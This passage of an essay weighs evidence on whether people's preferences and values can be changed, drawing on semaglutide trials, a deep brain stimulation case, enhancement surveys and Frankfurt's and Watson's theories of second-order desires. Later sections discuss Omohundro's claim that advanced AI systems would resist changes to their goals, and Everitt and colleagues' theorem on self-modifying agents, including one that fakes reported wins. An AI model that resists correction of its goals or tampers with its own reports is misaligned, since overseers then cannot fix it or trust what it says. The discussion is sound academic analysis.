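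Nausea might explain part of the effect. In Copenhagen, 31 of the 54 people on semaglutide reported it, compared with 4 of the 54 on placebo. If they drank less only because alcohol made them feel worse, the drug didn't change how much they wanted to drink. Klausen and colleagues think this is unlikely, because most of the stomach problems went away while the reduction in drinking lasted. The fall in craving is also evidence against this explanation. Singh and Das still consider nausea and early fullness possible explanations. People who can tell that they are on the real drug may also expect to crave less. In Colorado, however, the placebo group guessed their treatment correctly more often than the semaglutide group did.

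### How a weaker craving can serve a value

The people in Copenhagen had come for help to drink less. They wanted alcohol, but they also had a second-order desire to want it less. A man might want to be sober when he puts his children to bed. If this wish has a strength of 5 and his evening craving has a strength of 6, he will drink on most evenings. If a drug lowers the craving to 4, he will stay sober, although he cares about his children as much as before. Strohmaier and Messerli might say that one of his final preferences has changed, because his desire to drink for its own sake is weaker. But his values are the same, and he acts on them more often.

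Whether a weaker craving for alcohol is welcome depends on the person taking the drug. Hendershot and colleagues excluded anyone who was trying to drink less, and semaglutide still weakened their participants' craving. Someone who loves wine, drinks it with friends and sees nothing wrong with that might feel that the injection had taken something from them. The drug may also do less for someone like a widower who drinks to get through the evening, because it would leave his reason for drinking in place. Psychiatric News' *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption* reports Schacht and colleagues' warning that their findings may not apply to people who drink for relief rather than reward.

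All three trials measured craving, drinking and health, but not values. Someone who has been sober at bedtime for six months may come to care more about family life, or may stop thinking about it because it is no longer a struggle. Either would be a change in values caused by a change in appetite, and detecting it would take a longer study.

No one knows how long the weaker craving lasts after treatment. Klausen and colleagues did not track drinking after week 26, and Singh and Das note that no randomized trial has shown a lasting benefit once people stop taking such a drug. The closest evidence Woo and colleagues describe comes from rats given dulaglutide, a related drug. After treatment ended, the males still drank less but the females did not. Woo and colleagues also list 19 unfinished or unpublished human trials.

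### Electrodes and musical taste

In deep brain stimulation, a battery-powered device under the skin sends regular pulses to electrodes in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and sometimes for severe psychiatric illness. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a Dutch patient who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. His electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, the same region that semaglutide reaches in rats. Within six months, his score on the standard scale for the disorder fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

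Mr. B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. But whenever the stimulators ran down or went off by accident, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

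These returns make the case much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison would. Many things that change in the months after an operation could alter a person's taste in music, but it is harder to think of another cause that would come and go with a battery. Mantione and colleagues conclude that there is probably a direct causal link. The interruptions were accidents, though, not a planned test in which Mr. B. didn't know whether the current was on. It is also unclear how the current changed his taste. Mantione and colleagues suggest that it may have altered how his brain responds to rhythm and tone. They also consider that he had become more confident (he called himself "Mr. B. II") and that Cash's songs suited his new idea of himself. If so, his taste might return to normal because he loses that confidence when the battery runs down.

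Mr. B.'s case suggests that stimulation can change a taste that had been fixed for 40 years and that the old taste can survive beneath the new one, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Nor does his case show that anyone could cause such a change on purpose, since he agreed to surgery to relieve his obsessions and nobody was trying to change his taste in music. Stimulation alone didn't make him a Johnny Cash fan, because he became one only when he heard the right song. If he had heard a different radio station, he might have become a fan of another singer or of no one new.

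### What Parkinson's patients feared losing

Stories like this one, and worse ones about patients whose families no longer recognised them, have made people worry that stimulation changes more than it is meant to. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, asked Parkinson's patients before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many named cheerful traits such as humour or optimism, and others named kindness, integrity, independence or a good mind. Each patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, separately rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery and again 6 and 12 months after it. Forty-nine pairs completed all three rounds.

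On average, the ratings went up. After six months, 23 patients showed an increase of at least one standard deviation in at least one characteristic they had feared losing, 4 showed a decrease that large, and 22 showed no change that large. The care partners gave similar answers, with 21 patients up and 4 down. The patients' ratings at 6 and 12 months correlated at 0.83, so they were fairly but not perfectly consistent. By a rough calculation, that much inconsistency would produce about six falls of one standard deviation among the 147 ratings even if nobody had really changed, and the patients reported five. There is little sign of widespread losses, though a few of the five may well have been real.

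The rises are harder to interpret, because the study had no comparison group. Patients' medication often changes after surgery, and Wilt and colleagues mention that some Parkinson's drugs can lead to gambling, compulsive sexual behaviour and gorging on sweets. Patients and spouses may also have given higher ratings because they hoped the surgery had worked. But Parkinson's gets worse with time, so patients would be unlikely to become more like their old selves without treatment. And if general relief had caused the rises, one would expect them to be larger in patients whose movement improved more, but they weren't. A group of similar patients still waiting for surgery would have helped to separate these explanations.

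An uncontrolled study of this kind can show what happened to a group of patients, and it gives a better idea than a single case of how common a bad outcome is, but it can't show that stimulation caused the improvements. With 49 patients, it could also easily miss a harm that affects one in a hundred. All the patients had passed a careful assessment, none had dementia, and most had electrodes in a region concerned with movement, so the result may not apply to someone like Mr. B.

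The ratings also measured how far patients showed a characteristic, not how much they valued it. A woman who feared losing her sense of humour might joke as often as before and care less about whether she does. In their review, Wilt and colleagues found little evidence that stimulation changes the traits of people with Parkinson's, but most of the studies were small and only one was a randomized trial. They found very little research on goals and values. (Whether a patient who does change is still the same person is a separate question.)

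### Which preferences these methods reach

The best evidence of change concerns appetites. In three randomized trials, a drug weakened people's everyday craving for alcohol for as long as the researchers measured it. Exercises can shift some traits a little over several months. For values, the longest-lasting effect of known size came from a half-hour task given to students. Four weeks later, it had raised one value, which the students hadn't chosen, by less than half a standard deviation. None of these experiments let people pick a value, helped them change it and checked a year later whether the change had lasted. Without such an experiment, the lack of evidence for lasting change is little guide to how firmly values resist deliberate change.

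None of the methods can target a single preference, either. Semaglutide reduces appetite for food as well as alcohol. Hendershot and colleagues found that smokers on the drug cut down on cigarettes, although Klausen and colleagues found no effect on smoking. In Colorado, cannabis users on the drug used it on fewer days. A person who takes semaglutide to drink less may therefore also enjoy cooking less. Training can be aimed more precisely, at phoning one friend or keeping one desk tidy, but it works slowly and the person has to keep at it.

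The most direct methods also seem to need continuous use. Mr. B.'s old tastes returned when his battery failed, and semaglutide leaves the body after enough missed injections. This makes these methods different from the imaginary pill that stops someone from caring about a friend, because someone who runs out of semaglutide may get the old craving back and could then compare the two states and decide again. In the Copenhagen trial, five of the 14 people who dropped out of the placebo group left because they had obtained semaglutide elsewhere.

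## Which of their own traits people want to change

If people could change themselves easily, the effect on their values would depend largely on what they chose to change. *Do People's Desires to Change Their Personality Traits Vary With Age?* (2016) surveyed 6,800 adults aged 18 to 70 and found that, at every age, at least 78% wanted to improve on each of the five broad personality traits. Older adults wanted only slightly less change. These figures don't show whether someone who wants to be more outgoing would take a drug for it, or what people would change first.

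### Drugs for memory and drugs for kindness

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies on whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. People were much more reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as feeling at ease around others, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. According to *Attitudes toward pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, a review of 40 studies by Schelle, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014), 357 American students rated 19 traits. They were more willing to improve their memory than their mood, and they were reluctant to improve fundamental traits, including kindness and empathy.

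Moral disapproval doesn't seem to explain this reluctance. People who found an enhancement morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legal, but they weren't more willing to take it themselves.

Schelle and colleagues suggest that people may also care about effort. People value a good memory mainly for its results, so they lose little if a drug supplies those results. But they value the activity of getting on with others, and a drug might make that feel less like their own achievement. The traits people value for the activity itself are often the ones they consider fundamental, so the ranking of traits can't distinguish this explanation from one based on identity.

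An experiment with advertising lines supports the identity explanation. Riis and colleagues found that people were more interested in changing a fundamental trait when the line presented a drug as enabling their fundamental self rather than enhancing it, and the preference for changing less fundamental traits disappeared. Some people may have had a good reason to respond this way. A shy man who thinks of himself as warm but nervous might welcome a drug that removes the nerves, much as the drinkers in Copenhagen welcomed a weaker craving. But a slogan gives hardly any information about what a drug will do, so if one can remove people's reluctance to change fundamental traits, that reluctance would give them little protection against a company's marketing.

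### Moral traits come low on the list

People are also less interested in improving their moral traits than their other traits when no drug is involved. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Sun and Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew the participants well the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in morally relevant traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The difference remained after Sun and Goodwin accounted for current trait levels, which suggests it was not just because people already rated themselves highly on traits like honesty and had less room to improve.

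People generally wanted to improve most where they rated themselves worst, but this tendency was weaker for moral traits. Someone who admits to being rather unfair may therefore not be much keener than anyone else to become fairer. The ethicist Sarah Carter discusses the worry that the people who most need a moral enhancement may be the least likely to volunteer for one, and this finding gives that worry some support.

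Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, asked two groups of adults about 24 widely admired traits, which the paper calls character strengths. One group was 2,792 German speakers who had signed up for a study of ways to increase their well-being, and the other was 6,787 English speakers taking a free character survey online. On average, both groups wanted more of all 24 strengths. They were keenest to increase traits such as creativity, bravery, perseverance and hope, and less keen to increase honesty, kindness, fairness, forgiveness and humility.

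Gander and Wagner also gave 1,018 of the German speakers a real choice, asking them to pick one of the 24 strengths to train over the next eight weeks. If all the strengths had been equally popular, about 4% of people would have picked each one.

| Strength | Share who chose to train it |
|---|---|
| Self-regulation | 16% |
| Zest | 14% |
| Hope | 12% |
| Love | 10% |
| Honesty | 3% |
| Kindness | 1% |
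| Fairness | Under 1% |

The table probably exaggerates the gap, because people could choose only from the five strengths they had said they most wanted to increase, so someone who ranked kindness sixth couldn't train it. The online sample had not signed up for any training but ranked the 24 strengths in much the same order, which suggests that the ranking isn't just a result of studying people who signed up to become happier and might be unusually interested in traits that promise happiness.

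The popularity of self-regulation is surprising given the drug studies. Episcopal Cafe's *Few wish to be more kind* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who listed self-control among the traits that few of Riis and colleagues' participants wanted to enhance. The comparison is loose because the two groups differed in age and nationality, but it suggests that some people who would happily practise self-control for eight weeks would refuse a pill for it because they object to the pill itself.

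Spirituality was the one strength that people wanted more of if they already had a lot of it. For most of the others, those with the least wanted the most change. If people could easily alter themselves, they would tend to become more alike in those strengths, but the devout and the indifferent would move further apart in spirituality. Values that people hold as part of a religious or political identity might follow the same pattern as spirituality, although Gander and Wagner did not test this.

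### Why moral improvement appeals less

In four studies with 966 participants in Britain, Sun and Berman (2025, *What's In It for Me?*) tested several explanations for why people avoid changing their moral traits. Participants believed that they were already highly moral, and that other improvements would do more for their happiness and goals. The studies found no support for the idea that people avoid changing moral traits because they think these traits are harder to change, or because they think the rest of their personality depends on them.

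The identity result need not contradict the drug studies, because they measured different things. Riis and colleagues examined people's beliefs about which traits are fundamental to the self, while Sun and Berman asked how much changing one trait would change others. A person can regard kindness as the core of who they are without thinking that their punctuality depends on it.

According to London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, participants did not think that becoming more moral would make them worse off, but they expected to gain more from other changes, such as becoming more efficient. The definition of morality in the first study mentioned self-sacrifice, which might have put people off, so Sun and Berman left it out of the next one. An earlier version of the paper, *People Prioritize Well-Being Over Morality in the Context of Self-Improvement*, also reported that expected benefits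 influenced people's wishes more when people valued those benefits more. Someone who cares a great deal about achievement would be especially drawn to changes they expect to help them achieve more. This suggests that people's current values influence which traits they want to change.

Gander and Wagner reached a similar conclusion by comparing the 24 strengths. The more closely a strength was associated with moral character, the less people wanted to increase it. But strengths associated with moral character also tend to have weaker links with well-being, and once Gander and Wagner accounted for this, a strength's moral relevance no longer reliably predicted how much people wanted to increase it. In the online sample, the best predictor of wanting more of a strength was believing that it makes people happy.

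Many people believe they are already moral, but there is reason to doubt that they are right. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* describes a survey of 187,957 people in 11 European countries, who thought words like "faithful" and "honest" described them better than words like "clever" and "wise". Gander and Wagner asked partners, friends and relatives to rate the German speakers too. For a typical strength, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.37. For honesty the correlation was only 0.17, the lowest of all 24 strengths, so how honest people thought they were had little to do with how honest they seemed to those close to them. The partners, friends and relatives may be the ones who are wrong, since they can't see every lie.

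### Side effects on moral traits

These results might seem reassuring for moral values. If people used easy self-alteration to concentrate better and worry less, they would leave their honesty and kindness alone, and few people in Gander and Wagner's samples wanted less of any strength. (A trait is not a value, but someone who became less kind might well come to think kindness less important.)

Values tend to shift together, so someone who comes to care more about achievement may also care slightly less about benevolence. The available methods are also imprecise, as semaglutide's effect on appetite shows. A woman who makes herself less anxious so that she can sleep might also stop lying awake over a friend's illness, and then phone the friend less often, which she would not have chosen.

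Painkillers may already make people less empathetic, presumably without their intending it. *A pill as a quick solution* (Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research that linked painkillers to lower empathy. The proposed explanation is that the brain uses some of the same mechanisms to feel pain and to respond to other people's pain, so a drug that dulls one could dull the other.

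*Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Individuals* compared 25 healthy people who regularly took methylphenidate (the stimulant sold as Ritalin) to improve their performance with 39 similar people who had never used stimulants. The users were better at strategic thinking, but they also scored higher on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), were worse at understanding other people's feelings, and behaved less generously. The drug may have made them less caring, or people who care more about getting ahead may be readier to take it. With so few participants, the study couldn't separate the two possibilities.

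Side effects could also be good for other people. Love and gratitude were among the traits people most wanted more of, and someone who worries less about themselves may have more attention for others. So the evidence doesn't establish that moral traits would decline overall. The danger is that a decline might go unnoticed. Someone who takes something to feel calmer will check whether it worked, but has little reason to check whether they are still kind if they feel sure of it. Asking about traits one at a time also doesn't show how much kindness people would knowingly give up for a much calmer life.

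### What people say and what they might do

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions. In *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness*, 65.3% of 2,877 German students firmly refused to take drugs that would improve their mental abilities, even though these are among the traits people are least reluctant to enhance. The researchers varied the descriptions of the drugs and of the students' surroundings. Students were more willing when a drug promised a large and likely benefit or when many of their peers used it, and less willing when it was expensive, likely to have side effects or strongly disapproved of. Many students may therefore have refused because the product seemed doubtful, and they might answer differently if it were safe, cheap and popular.

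People may also misjudge what influences them. Schelle and colleagues report that in another survey, fewer than 10% of 1,547 German students said they would take such drugs because others did. Yet peers' use affected willingness to take them when researchers varied it without asking about it directly. If self-alteration became common, people who now expect to resist it might resist it less than they think.

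Students' actual drug use fits the stated preferences. *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement* (2026) notes that studies have consistently linked this use to concentrating, remembering and staying awake for longer. But while students can get stimulants, there is no comparable drug for becoming kinder, so their behaviour can't yet show whether they would refuse one.

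### Is the reluctance more than attachment to the present?

Someone who refuses to have their kindness altered may be acting on a value, or may only be attached to their current level of kindness. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check for status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They developed the test for objections to making people more intelligent. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would have bad consequences overall, and that lowering it would too, they need to explain why the present level is better than a slightly higher or lower one. Most possible levels can't be the best, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were.

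Bostrom and Ord base their suspicion of bias on experiments. In one, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, although with random assignment about half should have preferred the other gift. People don't choose their temperaments either. Suppose two sisters, one much kinder than the other, both refuse a pill that would make them slightly kinder and another that would make them slightly less kind. Their levels of kindness can't both be best for everyone, so each sister would need a reason why her own level is best for her.

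The reversal test applies to fewer people than one might expect, because most people don't claim that their present level is best. On average, Gander and Wagner's participants wanted to be somewhat kinder, though they wanted other changes more. Someone who would like to be kinder but won't take a pill for it cares about how the change happens. The test doesn't address that objection, because Bostrom and Ord deliberately limit it to whether the consequences would be good.

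People who reject change in both directions can defend their position in several ways. One argument, which Bostrom and Ord consider, is that evolution has already found the best level of a trait. This is weak for moral traits, because evolution favours whatever spreads genes, and cheating and cruelty may have done so. Another is that change could disrupt a man's marriage, job and friendships, which may all suit the person he is now. Bostrom and Ord would answer that the disruption would happen once and the benefits would last. He might also fear an unforeseen loss. They reply that there could be unforeseen gains as well, but this is less convincing if the change is permanent and he already likes his life.

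A person can also defend a middle level of a trait directly. In WashU's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, an interview about how people want to become more moral, Sun explains that people generally expected greater honesty to bring fewer benefits, both to themselves and to others. Someone who tells white lies to spare people's feelings could say that more honesty would hurt their friends and less would lose their friends' trust. This is the kind of reason the test requires, and it expresses a value. But it only supports some middle level of honesty, and the person would still need to show that they are already at that level.

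Attachment may be a better reply than it first appears. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and that acting on such fondness need not be irrational. They set this aside because they are asking what would be good for society, where one person's likings matter little. But when someone is deciding about their own temperament, their likings are part of what is at stake. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) also argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of answering their challenge, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

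*Moral Enhancement*, an article defending some deliberate changes to people's moral motives, argues that we plausibly have reason to preserve even our most fundamental characteristics only if they have some positive value. A man whose family has always known him for his grudges may feel that he would be someone else without them, but that feeling alone is a poor reason to keep them.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test, an extended version of the reversal test, can help distinguish attachment to a particular level of a trait from attachment to whatever level one has. They imagine a chemical in the water supply that would make everyone less intelligent. People take a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were at the start. They argue that it would be absurd to poison the water to prevent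 this, even though letting it happen has the same result as if people had enhanced themselves in the first place.

Suppose a woman who once refused a pill that would make her kinder now needs a long course of medicine that makes her less kind. To restore her usual level of kindness, she takes a remedy whose effect is permanent, so when the course ends she will become kinder than she has ever been. If she would go to some trouble to return to her old level, she probably values it. If she would let the change happen, her earlier refusal looks more like attachment to whatever she had. But she might have refused because she objected to taking a pill for that purpose, and she might let the change happen because it requires her to do nothing, which people often prefer for its own sake.

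## Whether current values would protect themselves

People who could alter their preferences would choose the changes using the preferences they already had. A woman who values honesty seems to have little reason to take a pill that would make her indifferent to lying, because she would be deciding while she still valued honesty. If this holds generally, people's values might stay quite stable even when they are easy to change. Writers on AI use the term "goal preservation" for an agent's tendency to refuse changes to its goals because it judges those changes by the goals it has now.

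### Gandhi and the pill

The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Someone offers Gandhi, who does not want anyone to be murdered, a pill that would make him want to kill people. *Preference stability*, a page on the forum LessWrong, explains why he would refuse:

1. Gandhi knows what the pill does.
2. He predicts that if he takes it, he will want to murder people and will go on to do so.
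3. More people will then be murdered than if he refuses.
4. He judges this outcome by what he wants now, and now he thinks it is bad.
5. He therefore refuses the pill.

Gandhi refuses the pill for the sake of the people he would kill if he took it, so his refusal doesn't depend on any attachment to his own character. He might be glad afterward if he took it, but he gives that later opinion no weight when he decides. He does need to know what the pill will do, because he would swallow it if he thought it was for headaches. People who alter one trait without foreseeing the side effects on another are in a similar position.

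The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a general version of the argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He claimed that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, whatever their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists learning to care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

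The same post describes systems that would accept new goals. One that had run out of money might agree to promote a marketer's products for payment. A defeated military system might accept new goals that kept some of its old ones rather than be destroyed. In both cases, partly replacing the system's present goals serves those goals better than the alternative would. The LessWrong user erratio raises the equivalent problem for Gandhi. Suppose only he can stop a researcher from completing a disastrous AI, and he can do it only by killing the researcher. Gandhi has a reason to take the pill if he wants as few people as possible to die, but not if he wants never to kill anyone himself.

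### Three ways to score the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an act in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. The agent multiplies a score by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If every step scores s, the total is:

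s + γs + γ²s + … = s / (1 − γ)

An agent's choice depends on which utility function it uses to score outcomes and on how it expects its future self to act. Imagine a novelist who rates each year by the quality of her writing. Her years average 0.5 and her discount factor is 0.9, so she values her future at 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. A pill would make her rate every year at 1, whatever she wrote. She would then stop trying, and her work would drop to 0.1 by her present standard.

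| Type of agent | How it scores the future | Refusing the pill | Taking the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, expecting to act as it does now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, correctly predicting how it will act | 5 | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that what they call a hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the highest score, because no other choice can yield a higher total. What they call an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might ruin its goals by accident.

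The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's initial policy (its rule for choosing acts) is the best one by its initial utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose acts that are best by that function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a new policy would do worse than the old one after some observation the agent might make, adopting it has a lower expected score than keeping the old one, so an agent that always picks the best option will not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to calculate faster.

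Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar result, but for an agent that modifies itself only if it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues showed that the agent's goals are safe even if it chooses at random between equally good options.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds only under fairly demanding conditions:

- The agent knows what each modification would do to it, and always chooses an option with the highest expected score.
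- It has a single utility function that can score every possible course of events.
- That function scores what happens in the world and takes no account of which utility function the agent has.
- The agent's modifications to itself don't affect what it goes on to observe.
- Nobody else changes the agent's goals.

Everitt and colleagues also let the agent make any modification at any time. This is unrealistic, but it makes the result stronger, since a less capable agent would have fewer chances to go wrong.

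They admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents score well on their initial utility function, because that is what such agents maximise. The theorem therefore describes what people would have to be like for their values to be safe, but it can't show that people would protect their values. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of self-deception. A chess-playing agent that would never alter its goal of winning might still alter the chess program to report false wins. The novelist could likewise keep her standards but surround herself with flatterers.

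### Which agent people resemble

People seem to value some things only for the pleasure they get from them, and others for reasons that don't depend on their own feelings. A woman who dislikes olives might happily take a pill that made her like them, because she would then enjoy eating them. She would refuse a pill that made her enjoy cruelty, however much pleasure it would give her. This is probably because she wants to avoid olives only while she dislikes them, but she objects to cruelty because of its victims, who would suffer just as much if she stopped minding.

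The participants in Molouki and colleagues' study seem to have been realistic about their values, since they said they would be displeased to care less about nearly any of them. Their answers don't show how much weight people should give to preferences they don't yet have.

Philosophers disagree about whether letting yourself lose a goal is a mistake. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it need not be. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. The paper accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and argues only that rationality doesn't require keeping it.

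A critic quoted in an online discussion of the paper replies that Marian is wrong not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and is giving up something necessary for getting one. One of the paper's defenders answers that she could take her current goal into account and still regard its failure as irrelevant in a future where she no longer has it. This answer seems right for a goal like eating cake whenever somebody offers it, which matters to most people only while they want cake. It is much less convincing for Gandhi, who wants people to stay alive whether or not he keeps wanting it.

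### Where the argument weakens

Having several values doesn't by itself defeat the argument. If a violinist weighed her music against her friendships in some settled way, that weighing would be her utility function, and she would protect it. But an ideal agent has little reason to change its values because it already does what they recommend, whereas people often don't. The violinist may believe that she should practise on Saturdays and still go out because she can't bear to disappoint anyone. Given her present priorities, she might decide to care less about her friends, much as the patients in Copenhagen wanted to crave alcohol less. Unlike those patients, she would be giving up part of one thing she values for the sake of another.

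People also don't have a ranking of every possible future. Many would not know whether they would rather be slightly more loyal and slightly less fair until asked, and their answer might depend on the wording of the question. Their judgements change with their state of mind, too. Gary Watson points out in *Free Agency* (reprinted in the anthology *Free Will*, 1982) that some desires affect a person's judgement only while they last, so that a thing seems worth pursuing only during the craving. This makes goal preservation dangerous if edits are quick and permanent. A man who is furious with his brother might use an edit to stop caring about him, and the next morning he would see no reason to reverse it. He would have protected the priorities he had that evening at the expense of those he has on most other days.

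People who are unsure what they value may have less reason to protect their current values. Everitt and colleagues note that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Few people behave like this. They go to university, move abroad and have children, knowing that they may come to care about different things. Perhaps they want something they can only partly describe, such as a good life, and treat their present values as a best guess about what it involves. If so, their goal stays the same while their guess improves. Someone unsure whether fish matter morally might welcome a pill that helped them think clearly about the question, but refuse one that simply made them certain.

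Some people may also want satisfaction for its own sake, which would make the novelist's pill attractive even by their present standard. Probably few people want nothing else, but someone hopelessly in love might give up a lot to fall out of it. Watson observes that an unsatisfied desire can be uncomfortable, which gives a person a reason to get rid of the desire, and that a tranquilliser or a cold shower may do this as well as getting the thing desired. People normally want the thing itself, but a lover who has given up hope of getting it can only get relief. If people could easily alter their preferences, they could get the same relief from a failed career or unwanted childlessness, as a deliberate form of adaptive preference.

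Wanting to become a better person can fall outside the theorem. A father may want to be more patient with his son only to make the boy happier, and a utility function that scores events in the world can include the boy's happiness. But he may also want to be patient for its own sake, because he cares what kind of person he is. He then prefers a more patient version of himself to the current one, so he would act on his present preferences by changing himself. The theorem excludes utility functions that score the agent's own character in this way.

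### Desires about desires

The father has a second-order desire, and such desires might help protect values where goal preservation can't. Frankfurt set out his theory of them in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Watson includes in his anthology. He distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act, which he calls a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for their drug, in order to understand them better, without wanting to take any. Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person. A creature without them, which he calls a wanton, may be very good at working out how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

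Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts whose physical addiction is the same and whose craving is equally irresistible:

- The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to win. He tries everything he can think of and always loses.
- The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to abstain, but he has no preference about which desire prevails.
- The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

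If cravings were easy to edit, the unwilling addict would remove his, and the willing addict would restore his whenever it weakened. The wanton addict has no view about what his desires should be, so he might do either, depending on what he happened to want that day. Second-order volitions could therefore stabilise people's desires. People might make many changes at first to bring their desires into line with the ones they wanted to have, but after that they would correct any desire that began to shift.

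On Frankfurt's account, this would also make people freer, since he defines free will as being able to have the will one wants. It wouldn't necessarily make them better, since he allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and irresponsibly, and that these volitions need not express a moral judgement.

### Why a higher desire should have more authority

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. Adding it to a conflict adds another competitor without giving any of them special status. A man who wants to drink may also want not to act on that want, but Watson saw no reason why the second desire should be any more his own than the first. The man might not care which of his second-order desires wins, which would make him a wanton at a higher level. A third-order desire wouldn't help, because the same question would arise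 about it.

Watson thinks people usually judge what to do before they judge their own desires. In his example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees no value at all in injuring his opponent, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. On Watson's account, a person's values are the principles and aims they would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as part of a good and defensible life. The player wants not to act on his urge because he has already judged the act worthless.

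Watson argues that people can't detach from all their values at once, because they can reject some only from the standpoint of others. This may be another source of stability, since a person considering an edit would always have some values left with which to assess it. But some of those values could favour the edit, so no particular value is guaranteed to last.

Frankfurt anticipated the problem of endless higher orders in his original essay, writing that a person's decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson replied that refusing to continue is arbitrary. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes how Frankfurt later conceded that his account had been "terribly obscure" and compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking for ever,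 but stopping is not arbitrary once they have found no conflict between their results and expect none. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a slightly different interpretation, in which the person must decide that more checking isn't warranted but need not believe that no conflict will ever turn up.

The comparison with checking a sum explains why someone may reasonably stop asking themselves questions. It is less helpful for explaining the authority of second-order desires, because rechecking a sum makes a correct answer more likely, but it is not clear what would make a second-order desire correct. Peeters also thinks Frankfurt's account demands too much self-control. He cites David Velleman's discussion of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman thinks the man became ill from trying to disown his hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends.

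In 1992 Frankfurt added that a person identifies with a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning they have no tendency to change their condition. This ends the series of questions without requiring another decision. But a person could be satisfied in this sense because they had thought carefully, or because a drug had removed their restlessness.

### Changing the desires that do the judging

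People could also alter their second-order desires. The unwilling addict could end his conflict by taking a pill that removed his craving, or one that removed his wish to be free of it. Because he wants to be free of the craving, he would prefer the first pill, but he might take the second on an evening when the craving was overwhelming. He would then be a willing addict, and would use whatever means he had to stay addicted. An observer who looked only at his new desires could not tell that he had once hated his addiction.

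In his introduction to the anthology, Watson makes a similar point about the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people to be content with their lives. He suggests that they might have second-order volitions and act on them. Frankfurt's theory can explain what is wrong with a compulsion, which defeats a person's higher desires, but has difficulty with indoctrination, which shapes those desires. Watson concedes in a footnote that the objection applies equally to his own theory. Both theories depend on how a person's motives fit together, and someone whose motives had all changed together could meet the conditions of either.

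The Gandhi argument applies to second-order desires. Someone who wants to be moved by kindness can foresee that losing that wish would make them less kind, and so refuse a pill that would remove it. But they have to recognise the threat beforehand. If the wish weakened as an unforeseen side effect of some other change, they would have less reason to object afterwards.

### Whether learning can change final preferences

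People also change their minds by learning, which seems different from taking a pill to alter their preferences. Learning clearly changes instrumental preferences, but philosophers disagree about whether it can also give someone a good reason to change a final preference.

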